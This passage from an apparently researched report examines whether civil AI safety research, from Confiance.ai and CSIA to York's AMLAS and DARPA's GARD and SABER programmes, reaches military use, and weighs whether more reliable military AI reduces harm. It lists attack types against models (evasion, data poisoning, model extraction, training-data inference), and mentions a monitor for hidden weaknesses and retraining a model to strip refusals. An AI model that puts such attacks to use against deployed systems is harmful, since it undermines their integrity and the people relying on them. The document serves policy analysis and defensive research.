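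The catalogue has nine groups of components, including data management, robustness, explanation of results and uncertainty estimation. IRT SystemX's *DQM* (2025) presents one component, a library that SystemX wrote with Atos and CEA to measure how well a dataset covers a given design domain. Another component, TADkit, combines more than ten methods for detecting anomalies in time-series data.

IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes three trials at member companies. In one, Air Liquide's model for counting gas bottles in camera images made mistakes at night and in bad weather. The company's engineers used generative AI to turn night images into day images, removed raindrops and snowflakes, and reached a precision above 98 per cent without retraining the model. In another, Renault's weld inspection system worked in principle, but the company's quality managers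 were reluctant to use it on critical welds, so the partners evaluated the system's robustness and explanations from end to end.

The third trial, at Thales, dealt with detecting "objects of interest" in aerial images. Thales checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data and used the trust scores to evaluate and monitor performance. SystemX called these the first steps needed before a learning component could go into a critical system. It did not say what the objects were, or whether the images came from civil or military aircraft.

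### Open licences and a permanent home

The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. Six of its members (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) spent a year preparing a successor, with support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. The successor, a Brussels non-profit called the European Trustworthy AI Association, began in September 2025 and took over more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools. More than 30 organisations have joined, including defence companies.

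The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) states that the method and tools carry open-source licences in order to "guarantee freedom of use". Under the usual definition, an open-source licence cannot exclude any field of activity, including military use. A missile manufacturer may therefore use the tools on the same terms as a hospital, whether or not it belongs to the association.

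The association plans its releases around the needs of its members' engineering teams, offers them expert support and spreads the cost of maintenance among them. A defence contractor that wants better monitoring for infrared cameras can ask for it, and the other members will share the cost.

Members of the original consortium also had access to the software before the public. In 2021 the government planned for software to be delivered every year and transferred to the industrial members from the first results onwards. If the partners kept to that plan, the four defence contractors could use the first version, due at the end of 2021, a little over two years before the public release.

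The association compares its task with the birth of software engineering, which it traces to two conferences organised by NATO's science council in 1968 and 1969. Companies had begun to rely on programs that were late, expensive and unreliable, and the conferences started a search for better methods. Civil industry everywhere adopted the results. By this account, a military alliance helped found the discipline that Confiance.ai wants to extend to AI.

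### CSIA and the move to generative AI

Confiance.ai dealt mainly with models that classify or predict. Its successor, CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), covers generative and hybrid AI. SystemX announced the 48-month project on 26 June 2026. The industrial partners are Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and two newcomers, Octopize and Safenai. The academic partners are SystemX, Paris-Saclay University and ONERA, the aerospace research agency, which the French defence ministry oversees.

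Five of the nine industrial founders of Confiance.ai are missing from this list, including both car industry companies. Three of the four that stayed are defence contractors. At its launch, the new project depended more heavily on defence companies than Confiance.ai had, though it remains open to new partners and the balance may change.

Hybrid AI combines a trained network with physical equations or logical rules. A hybrid ship-routing system, for example, might use a network to propose routes and a fixed rule to reject any that cross water too shallow for the hull. The industrial partners want to design generative AI systems that are valid, transparent, secure and compliant with new rules and standards. SystemX plans to add tools for describing a system's intended purpose and design domain, assessing its robustness and uncertainty, monitoring it in use and anonymising data.

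The partners will try these tools on about ten applications, three of which SystemX has described. The first is the chatbot for historical flight data, where they aim to demonstrate and evaluate the properties that would justify trusting its answers. The second uses machine learning to help air traffic controllers allocate runways and order arrivals and departures. Thales already sells a product of this type. Its company article *Trustworthy AI* says that Singapore has chosen its NexGen system, which uses AI to optimise the flow of aircraft.

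The third application uses deep reinforcement learning to generate routes for ships. A program tries many routes in a simulator, receives a score for each and gradually adjusts its choices to raise it. A shipping line might reward low fuel consumption and punctual arrival. A navy could add a penalty for every minute within range of a hostile radar, then train and check the program in the same way. SystemX doesn't mention this use, and a navy would have to supply its own data on the radars.

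SystemX named no funder for CSIA when it announced the project and mentioned no restriction on the use of the results.

### Why the companies take part

Sana Tmar, who leads CSIA, says that the industrial partners join to get methods and tools that comply with European regulation. One aim of the project is to adapt the method to the EU's AI Act, particularly its rules on high-risk systems. This reason for joining applies mostly to civil products, because the act does not cover systems designed and used only for military purposes.

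Thales gives a broader reason, calling trust a prerequisite for deploying AI at scale in critical domains, including defence. In Thales's account of the white paper, the company's AI expert Juliette Mattioli says a supplier has to provide evidence because "simply saying that it works is not enough". Computer Weekly's *Thales* reports that the company's chief scientist, Marko Erman, made the same point about air defence and flight control. Critics infer from procurement rules that assurance could allow the use of weapons whose capabilities have not changed, and Thales, which has products to sell, says much the same about its own market. In a civil example, Renault's weld inspection system already worked, but the doubts of the people who would have to rely on it held it back.

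In 2021 the French government expected the programme to lower the cost of developing AI products, give France control of the technology and provide a technical basis for the coming European law. Bruno Bonnell, who was in charge of France 2030, said in 2024 that the aim had been to turn French excellence in AI research into industrial leadership. None of these aims depends on whether the customers are civilian or military.

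### What the same companies do in defence

In 2024, Thales and CEA, both founders of Confiance.ai, made a renewable three-year agreement to work together on generative AI for defence and security. They are developing language models, and models that also interpret images, mainly for intelligence and command. CEA-List's *Thales and CEA partner on trusted generative AI for defence and security* describes an intelligence system that would extract and compare information from websites, social media and sensors in a theatre of operations, then draft a summary. In a coalition, a system would translate technical terms between languages and turn an operator's intention into a sequence of actions. The partners want to speed up the cycle in which commanders observe, orient themselves, decide and act.

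Alexandre Bounouh, the head of CEA-List, named his teams' expertise "in AI safety and security" as part of what CEA would bring. One founder of Confiance.ai thus offered its safety expertise to another for military generative AI, although the announcement does not mention Confiance.ai. Like the flight chatbot, the planned intelligence assistant would take a question in ordinary language, search records and write an answer. Tests of whether the chatbot's answers match its records would therefore be useful to the team that builds the assistant. However, the two projects began two years apart, and neither Thales nor SystemX has said that the projects exchange results.

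Thales now does most of its defence work on AI through cortAIx, the accelerator it launched in 2024, which has more than 800 specialists. Naval Group owns 20 per cent of cortAIx France, which gives it a part in running the company. Thales says the two will work on decision support, systems that let an operator control several vehicles at once, and electronic warfare, where AI would identify signals and locate radars.

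Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter, signed a partnership with Thales on 18 November 2025. It covers AI for observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control in crewed and uncrewed aircraft during military operations. Dassault Aviation (2025) describes this AI as "controlled and supervised" but does not say which decisions a person will make. The companies also say their work respects the AI Act, so they present at least part of a civil law as a guide for combat aircraft.

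The European Defence Fund pays for AIDA, a three-and-a-half-year project of 28 companies and research centres. CR14, an Estonian organisation, coordinates it, and Thales leads the technical work. The partners are building a software agent that detects and responds to cyberattacks on the computers of combat aircraft, alone or with some human involvement. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Thales to lead European AI-driven cyberdefence project for aircraft systems*, Thales plans to test a prototype against attacks aimed at the AI itself, and its own team of hackers will check how robust the agent is. AIDA is therefore military-funded safety research for a military system, and a contractor that can get such funding does not have to wait for a civil consortium to develop robustness methods.

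### The search for a transfer

Thales's structure provides a route from research to weapons. Thales (2025) explains that one branch of cortAIx, the Labs, supplies methods and tools for trustworthy AI engineering to the company's operating units and to a second branch, the Factory. The Factory turns them into working applications and serves defence customers first. Fateh Kaakai, who co-wrote the white paper containing the Confiance.ai cycle, works at the Labs.

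The programme and the defence work also involve some of the same people. Mattioli chaired the steering committee of Confiance.ai and is the first author of that white paper, which covers military target recognition. Her co-authors Kaakai and Barreteau also worked on the European Defence Agency paper by Costa Giraldo and colleagues. All three could apply what they learned in one project to another without a formal transfer.

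In March 2024, SystemX wrote that the programme had enabled its partners in several sectors, including defence, to rethink their engineering and use more AI in their critical systems. This is the strongest public statement that defence companies used the method in their work. It does not name a military system, and a company such as Thales could have applied the method only to its civil avionics.

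The trial with aerial images is the closest to a weapons application. Thales' *Trustworthy AI*, a position paper of June 2026, reports that the company first used results from Confiance.ai to explain the output of object-detection algorithms. Thales also makes TALIOS, a pod that the Rafale carries to find targets and guide weapons to them by laser. Thomas Delavallade, one of the company's AI specialists, uses target detection with TALIOS as his example of a function that people must be able to trust. He says that if something goes wrong, engineers must be able to trace how the model reached its decision and which data it learned from. He adds that Thales already designs for this, although no regulation requires it to.

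The public record supports a connection between Confiance.ai and its members' defence work through shared staff, shared laboratories and a shared method. Thales has documented its work on explaining object detection in Confiance.ai and its use of object detection in a targeting pod, but not that the pod uses results from the programme. No document described here from Thales, SystemX or their partners identifies a Confiance.ai component in a military product, or a military product developed with the full method. Dassault Aviation and Thales did list Confiance.ai among the collaborations on which their AI applications rely, but they were presenting a white paper on sustainable aviation.

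It does not mention components, but that is weak evidence that none went into products. Many of the tools leave no trace in a finished product. An engineer who uses the data-quality library to find gaps in a set of training pictures will fill them, train the model and deliver only the model. When an open-source component goes into a product, its licence usually requires the manufacturer to include a notice, but only the customer receives it. The customer for a targeting pod is an air force, which has no reason to publish the notice.

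Even a proven transfer from Confiance.ai to Thales might have changed little, because Thales was working on the problem before the programme existed. It joined DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable machine learning, in 2018 and set out its own principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. Thales took the diagram of the W-shaped cycle from Confiance.ai, but for the cycle itself the white paper cites public guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published in 2021, the programme's first year. Some ideas may also have passed from Thales to Confiance.ai, since a Thales expert chaired the steering committee.

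The budget was also small by Thales's standards. The thirteen founders together had 45 million euros over four years. Thales says it invests more than four billion euros a year in research and development, so that sum is about 0.3 per cent of what Thales alone would spend in the same period.

Thales could have written the Confiance.ai method alone, but its competitors, customers and regulators would have had less reason to accept it. In 2024 the partners hoped to make the method a de facto worldwide standard, and trials at a carmaker and a gas company help them argue for it. Thales also takes part in a French group on defence standards, under the defence ministry's AI agency and its procurement agency. The group aims to speed up the deployment of AI in military systems. If it adopted the method, every supplier to the French armed forces might have to follow it, including those that never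 joined the programme.

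## Evidence from other programmes that results reach military use

Confiance.ai shares staff and a development method with its members' defence work, but the available documents do not show that any of the programme's components were used in a weapon. Records from other programmes are more detailed. A European agency published the list of standards on which it based its advice on military AI, a DARPA official described a hand-over of safety tools, and a British defence directive cites its sources in footnotes.

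### Three grades of evidence

A shared organisation is the weakest grade of evidence. The same company, laboratory or person works on both civil safety research and a military system, so knowledge can pass between the two without leaving a trace, or may not pass at all. For example, a defence contractor's membership of the AI safety consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, is alone only evidence of this grade.

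The evidence is stronger when the research programme and the armed forces use the same method, tool or standard, as they would if an air force ran the flight model's number-checking program on its own maintenance logs. This does not prove that the method came from the research, since the armed forces may have had it first.

Dependence, the strongest grade, means that the military side would have achieved much less without the civil project. It is also the hardest grade to establish, because contractors seldom explain publicly what they would have done otherwise. Outsiders can still examine what the military side had before the transfer and whether it had the money and staff to fill the gap alone.

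### A defence guide built on civil standards

The European Defence Agency published the TAID Working Group's white paper on 9 May 2025. Volunteers wrote the paper, which grew out of an agency workshop that more than 200 people attended in September 2023. Ten of the sixteen authors came from companies, including seven from Airbus, Indra, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Four worked for defence ministries or the agency, and two for universities. The recommendations do not commit any government.

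Most of the framework comes from civil sources. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, draws on a NIST framework for managing risk, and follows the W-shaped development cycle from civil aviation. The European Defence Agency's *Standards and Regulations Annex* (2025) lists 56 standards, all from civil bodies, including rules for car electronics and railway signalling. About half of the standards were still unfinished.

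One reason for borrowing is that military systems also operate in peacetime, when a military aircraft may share airspace with airliners. The white paper identifies peacetime use as a key reason to comply with both civil and defence rules. Companies such as Airbus and Thales also have a commercial reason, because one process for both markets costs less than two.

The defence version changes the civil material where an enemy was expected to interfere. The list of roles around an AI system comes from an ISO standard and includes provider, customer and "subject", meaning anyone the system affects. In the defence version, subjects include allies, neutrals and opponents. It also adds a formal transfer of risk from supplier to user, because only the state may use force.

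A larger change concerns the operational design domain, which stays nearly fixed in civil aviation because regulators control flight paths and announce changes long in advance. In war the enemy can change it overnight, as in Thales's example of tanks hidden under vegetation. The white paper's version uses anti-aircraft missile batteries instead of tanks, and engineers have to retrain a fighter aircraft's recogniser before its next mission.

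The usual tests take longer than one night. Suppose the engineers have only 30 pictures of the newly covered batteries, and the retrained model recognises all of them. By the 3/n rule, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about one battery in ten. A civil authority would wait for more pictures, but an air force may prefer that risk to flying with the old model. The paper therefore calls for a new procedure, "incremental qualification", that lets the approving authority weigh the safety of the system against the needs of the mission.

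The paper also separates safety, which concerns accidents such as a missile firing on the ground, from survivability, which concerns deliberate attack. A system can fail its mission without endangering its crew. Civil safety standards cover only part of what a military buyer has to assess.

The paper illustrates its method of assessment with fictional cases of civil technology in military use. In one, an air force installs a collision-avoidance system with a civil certificate in its aircraft and keeps the same design domain, which the paper rates as neutral or an opportunity. In another, a developer tries to reuse an obstacle detector from road vehicles but fails because it lacks the data to redefine the detector's domain. Invented cases don't prove that any transfer has happened, but these indicate what specialists in military AI expect to carry over.

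The white paper's passage on European independence describes a more direct link between safety techniques and military use. An armed force may distrust AI technology from outside Europe because it could contain a hidden weakness. The white paper suggests that an independent monitor able to detect unintended behaviour may be enough to justify authorising the technology. Whether the armed force used the technology at all would then depend on the monitor.

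For generative AI, the paper recommends a standard way to evaluate general-purpose models in mission planning, threat analysis and decision support. The evaluation would test for invented information, among other faults, and could adapt the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Although the Act is a civil law that exempts armed forces, it could therefore still influence how they test language models.

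The white paper is clear evidence of a shared method at the level of guidance, and some evidence of dependence. It reports that the agency's own classification of defence technology contained little on trustworthy AI, so the civil standards filled a gap. Defence ministries could have filled part of that gap themselves, since NATO and the United States have long had their own engineering standards, some of which it cites. But drafting military equivalents of dozens of AI standards would have taken years. The white paper offers no evidence on whether any company has changed a weapon because of it.

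### AMLAS and the British defence directive

The University of York's AMLAS is a method for producing a safety case for a machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, lists healthcare, cars and manufacturing as fields where machine-learning components were already in use.

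The method has six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a car that has to recognise road signs.

1. Engineers describe the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards.
2. They turn the safety requirements for the car into requirements that they can test on the model.
3. They show that the data suit those requirements.
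4. They justify how they trained the model.
5. They verify it on data that it has not seen.
6. They test it on the car's own hardware and plan how to monitor it in service.

At each stage they fill in a template that links a claim to its evidence. To test the effect of fog, for example, they add more of it to the test pictures until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which happens at a level of 0.5 in York's illustration. The claim stands if the car will never meet thicker fog. An army could fill in the same template for a supply truck, but it would have to allow for smoke that an enemy releases on purpose.

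AMLAS's developers say that it has supported guidance in defence, citing Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory. They have an interest in the method's success, and they do not say which parts of the guide came from AMLAS.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that applies to every British defence project that includes AI, recommends that developers show their data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A footnote credits these four properties to a 2021 paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson also helped to create AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues name the same paper as the initial basis for AMLAS. Part of York's research has therefore reached official defence policy.

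The requirement for balance shows why a defence ministry would want this research. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 on a road is an ambulance. A model that never labels a vehicle an ambulance is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every ambulance. Developers can correct this by including a higher proportion of ambulances in the training data than there is on the road. The UK Ministry of Defence makes the same point about rare classes in general.

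However, the paper's lead author, Ashmore, worked at Dstl, so this wasn't simply a transfer from civil to military research. A defence scientist helped to write the research on which York built its method, and his own ministry later drew on it. The ministry is unlikely to have depended heavily on this work, because it already employed someone who knew the subject well enough to write about it.

The case also provides little evidence about generative AI. Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not on large language models.

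### GARD and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

When DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), its programme on deceptive attacks, it gave a civilian example: a self-driving car that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Civilian companies did much of the work. Intel led one team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* credits researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago with a set of public tools.

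The best known of these is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that developers can run on their own models. It covers four kinds of attack:

- **Evasion:** the attacker alters an input, for example with a sticker on a vehicle, so that the model misreads it.
- **Poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the training data, so that the model learns something false.
- **Extraction:** the attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy.
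- **Inference:** the attacker uses a model's answers to find out what was in its training data.

A second GARD tool, Armory, uses the toolbox to test different defences against the same attacks under the same conditions. A defence that works only against the attack its inventor chose should fail these tests. DARPA (2021) announced that its researchers had put these tools in a public repository.

The toolbox is older than the programme. The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025), which recommends the toolbox for checking military AI, describes it as IBM's and cites a paper from July 2018, seven months before DARPA announced GARD. IBM therefore brought an existing tool into a military programme, and DARPA's money presumably helped to extend it.

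The reported hand-over to the Pentagon had taken place by March 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, as saying that "some of those tools and capabilities" had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the American armed forces. Turek added that the receiving office could customise the tools for military needs, and that Google researchers had helped create some of the algorithms.

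Turek did not name the toolbox. It was probably included, since Armory relies on it and the Department of War's operational testing office presents both on its website. But the office may not have used the tools it received, and Turek did not mention any military system that it had tested.

GARD is good evidence that military and civil researchers shared a tool, but poor evidence that the military depended on it. The Pentagon asked for ten million dollars for the programme in the 2024 budget year alone, and it was paying several teams to solve this problem. Without IBM's library, one of those teams would have had to write another, which would have taken some months. Civil researchers might also have lost their emerging habit of testing with the same tool.

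### From military funding to civil tools

Much of what GARD produced went to civil users. The OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, presents the library to developers in any field. A branch of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, now hosts the library. The toolbox also appears in AI4Media's *Intermediate toolset for robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI* (2023), a report from a civil European research project. A bank or hospital can therefore test its models with software that the American military helped fund.

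DARPA intended this. According to DefenseScoop, Turek said the agency released open-source tools to improve defences throughout machine learning. The Pentagon also benefits because it buys commercial AI and because outside users find and fix faults in the tools. The tools for verifying neural networks have a similar history of mixed funding.

This complicates the idea of keeping civil safety research away from the military. A university that refused every result funded by the military would have to give up some of its standard tools. If it kept using them, it could hardly object in principle to armed forces using the improved versions, though it could still object to particular uses.

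### Safety research that the Pentagon buys directly

Two years after the GARD hand-over, DARPA was again paying for robustness research, this time by weapons companies. Its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme looks for weaknesses in military systems that use AI. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports February 2026 contracts of 4.7 million dollars for Lockheed Martin and 3.9 million for BAE Systems.

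The companies will examine autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. They must develop several kinds of attack, including physical tricks, attacks on the AI itself, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare. For example, a team might jam a drone's radio link while showing its camera a misleading pattern. A software library that attacks one model on a researcher's computer cannot reproduce all of these attacks.

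According to the same report, DARPA officials warned that there was no way to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses. If they were right, the armed forces still had no working method for assessing complete systems, whatever the Pentagon's AI office did with the GARD tools.

The report mentions no civil research behind SABER. The toolbox includes three of the attacks the report names (poisoned data, misleading patches and model theft), so it would be a sensible starting point for the contractors, but that is a guess. SABER is more useful as evidence about whether military robustness depends on civil research. Like Europe's AIDA project, it pays defence contractors directly for robustness research, which weakens any claim that weapons would stay unreliable without civil projects.

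A partnership between Vanderbilt University and the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a clearer link to earlier research. In May 2024, the partners announced plans to develop ways of assuring AI, at first for the Air Force's autonomous vehicles (Friends of ORNL, 2024). Their example was the X-62A VISTA, an experimental aircraft that had recently carried the Air Force secretary through simulated combat manoeuvres under AI control.

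The announcement describes Vanderbilt's existing research on machines that combine learning software with physical parts as a foundation for the new work. The same university is therefore involved in both, and the announcement claims that its knowledge would carry over. It doesn't identify a particular method or say whether civil or military funders paid for the earlier research.

The partners said the assurance was meant to give decision-makers the confidence to adopt and deploy AI quickly, and to provide the evidence that Air Force systems need for permission to operate. The researchers' stated aim was thus the wider military use that critics expect from assurance. But the announcement came at the start of the project, so it contains no results and cannot show that the project got the aircraft permission sooner.

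### AI companies and their defence partners

Generative AI can also reach military systems through partnerships between AI companies and contractors. Help Net Security lists OpenAI with Anduril, Microsoft with Palantir, and Meta with Lockheed Martin. It describes them as efforts to put advanced models into military tools and mentions no joint safety research.

The contractor may still benefit from safety work through the model itself, as the armed forces do when a laboratory sells to them directly. The contractor would lose some of that benefit if either partner retrained the model for military tasks, for instance to remove refusals.

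Dependence is more plausible here than in the other cases, because few contractors could train a comparable model. But a contractor that lost one partner could turn to another company, or to a model whose weights anyone can download. So it might depend heavily on the civil AI industry without depending on any one laboratory's safety team. Safety is also hard to separate from capability in such a model, since a summary without invented facts is both safer and more useful.

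### Counting transfers

Cases like these can't show how common transfer is. They come to light because an official gave a talk, a university announced a partnership or a ministry published its footnotes. A contractor that reads a paper without disclosing it leaves no such public record.

A 2025 study in *Nature* used a more systematic method, linking computer-vision papers to surveillance patents. Researchers could do the same for AI safety by collecting several years of safety papers and identifying the patents citing them that have a military owner or use. They would also need a comparison group of other AI papers from the same years, because the number of safety papers cited in military patents could, on its own, make safety research seem unusually likely to reach military use. If 40 of 2,000 safety papers and 90 of 3,000 other papers were cited in military patents, the shares would be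 2 and 3 per cent, so safety research would reach military patents less often than other AI research.

Counting patent citations would miss much military use, because governments can keep military inventions secret and few people patent a way of choosing test data. Patent examiners also add citations, so the inventor may never have read the cited paper. Even a perfect count would show only that the inventions share methods with the papers, not that they depend on them.

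Official guidance may be a better place to count military uses of safety research, because such research often ends up in rules and procedures. The European annex, with its 56 civil standards, already provides a small count of this kind, and the footnotes of the British directive could provide another. None of the documents behind these cases measures how often AI safety research as a whole reaches military use.

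### The cases and their grades

| Case | Shared organisation | Shared method, tool or standard | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiance.ai and its defence members | Yes | Yes, a development cycle | Not shown |
| White paper by the TAID Working Group | Yes | Yes, civil standards with military changes | Some evidence, since the standards filled a gap |
| AMLAS and the British directive | Yes | Yes, four requirements for data from a common source | Unlikely, since a defence scientist led the original paper |
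| GARD and the toolbox | Yes | Yes, though no military test is on record | Weak, since DARPA was funding such tools itself |
| SABER | No civil link reported | Overlapping types of attack only | None shown |
| Vanderbilt and Oak Ridge | Yes | Earlier research named as a foundation, but no particular method | Not shown |
| AI companies and contractors | Yes | Probably, inside the model | Plausible for the model, unclear for the safety work |

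## Whether more reliable military AI does less harm

Civilian safety research has reached military guidance and toolkits, though no public record shows a weapon that depends on it. People who accept this evidence can disagree about whether the transfer does good. Some expect safety methods to reduce harm to bystanders once militaries adopt them, while others expect the methods to lead armed forces to use more AI weapons.

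The case for transfer runs as follows.

1. Armed forces will deploy AI whether or not civil researchers help them.
2. Weapons law and military rules demand testing, so armed forces have a use for better methods.
3. Better assurance lowers the rate at which military AI makes mistakes.
4. Withholding safety methods therefore costs lives.

The case against transfer starts from the same rules.

1. Armed forces field an AI weapon only when they have evidence that it is reliable.
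2. Better assurance therefore brings more AI weapons into service.
3. Harm grows with use.
4. A reliable weapon also carries out an unjust order more reliably.

### Deployment with or without help

There is good evidence that military AI is coming regardless. The White House memorandum of June 2026 orders American agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. On 30 November 2026 Pentagon officials set dates for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the officials, the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

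*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists AI-enabled systems that Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Turkey, Israel and Estonia have already deployed. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding, a political scientist, expects many states to copy Israel's use of AI to recommend targets, with people still making the final decision.

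But armed forces also decide how much AI to deploy, for which tasks and how soon. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could pursue a chosen target after losing their radio link, yet operators flew them by hand until the final dive. Just Security reads current Pentagon policy as not authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has never directly stated that it deploys none. A refusal to help might therefore affect how far an army moves along the scale from office work to autonomous attack, even if it can't keep AI out of the army.

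Advocates of sharing safety research with the military can argue that one laboratory's refusal would hardly affect decisions about deployment. That is probably true, but it also weakens the case for helping, because a project too small to slow deployment may also be too small to save many lives. The exception would be a project that supplies something the armed forces lack and cannot get elsewhere.

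### What weapons reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target without hitting civilians indiscriminately. To answer that, they need to know how widely a shell's impacts scatter, or how often an AI target-recognition system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in the places where the army expects to fight. The article sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no test, so a state can decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

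The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews under its own policy. The current version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires two rounds of approval by senior officials for most autonomous weapons.

Before full development begins, three officials check the design and the test plans. The weapon has to complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or request input from its operator. Before the weapon can enter service, a slightly different group of three must check the results and approve it. They need evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also need a legal review, trained operators and a plan for monitoring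 the weapon in use.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior approvals but still need testing and a legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, and supervised systems that defend a base or ship by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior approvals for an urgent military need.

Software that isn't part of a weapon falls outside the directive. A language model that drafts a target list on a staff officer's computer may therefore never undergo this review, even though its mistakes could kill as many people as a drone's. CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system would close that gap, and a broad reading of "means or method of warfare" in Article 36 might also close it.

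Supporters and critics of the directive describe its effect in similar terms. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it exists to let the department field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needs them. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling their development. Human Rights Watch (2023), which reviewed the directive with the clinic, calls it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

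Practice may be looser than the text. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office by half and had awarded contracts to four makers of advanced models in less time than testing and risk assessment normally take. In her view, the models would probably have failed the usual standards for critical military systems.

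This creates a problem for both arguments. If the rules are strict in practice, some weapons will fail their reviews and stay out of service, so armed forces will not deploy AI regardless. Better assurance would then help some of those weapons pass. If the rules are loose, critics have less reason to fear that assurance will lead to more weapons, but advocates can't assume that anyone will use the better methods. In the United States, the rules look strictest for offensive autonomous weapons and loosest for decision support, where armed forces mostly use language models. Safety research on language models is therefore less likely to determine whether the Pentagon uses them, and less certain to change how it uses them.

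The AI Now Institute wants a moratorium on military AI until rigorous evidence shows that it is fit for use. This would impose strict rules on every system and make assurance research the way to end the ban. Supporters of the moratorium therefore have a reason to fund that research if they want safety, and to oppose it if they hope the ban will last.

### What counts as an error

Assurance lowers an error rate only if someone acts on the test results, for example by restricting use. Suppose a recogniser fails on 1 per cent of vehicles by day and 13 per cent at night, and a third of its uses are at night. The overall error rate is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 13), or 5 per cent. A commander who learns this and bans night use cuts the error rate to 1 per cent and the number of uses by a third, without changing the software. In this example, assurance reduces both errors and use, contrary to what critics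 expect.

The Pentagon measures errors against what commanders intend. Its directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander lawfully accepts that an attack will kill two bystanders, and it does, the weapon has made no error by this definition. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets".

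It can even be unclear whether an attack was intended. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones search the area and attack tanks one by one, a tester could count those attacks as correct because they hit the right kind of tank, or as errors because nobody chose those tanks individually. The same test record would therefore give very different error rates depending on how the tester counted.

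A lower error rate therefore protects civilians only as far as commanders intend to protect them and clearly understand what they are ordering. In its memorandum, the White House expects AI to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". That might happen, but precision alone would not be enough.

### A simple model of unintended harm

Let N be the number of times an armed force uses a system in a year and e the share of uses that end in a wrongful strike. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

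H = N × e

Suppose an army uses a system 100 times a year with an error rate of 5 per cent, so it can expect five wrongful strikes a year. Better assurance then helps its engineers cut the error rate to 1 per cent, and because commanders now trust the system, they use it 1,000 times a year. The army can now expect ten wrongful strikes a year, twice as many as before, even though the system is more reliable. At the lower error rate, the expected number of wrongful strikes is higher than before if the army uses the system more than 500 times a year.

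| Situation | Uses a year | Error rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Break-even | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Commanders use it ten times as often | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| The same, but the enemy adapts | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

In general, harm falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. Similarly, a more efficient engine can raise total fuel consumption if people run it enough. The last row of the table shows what happens when a test result no longer holds. At a true error rate of 3 per cent, the break-even point drops to about 167 uses, but a commander who relies on the old figure won't know it.

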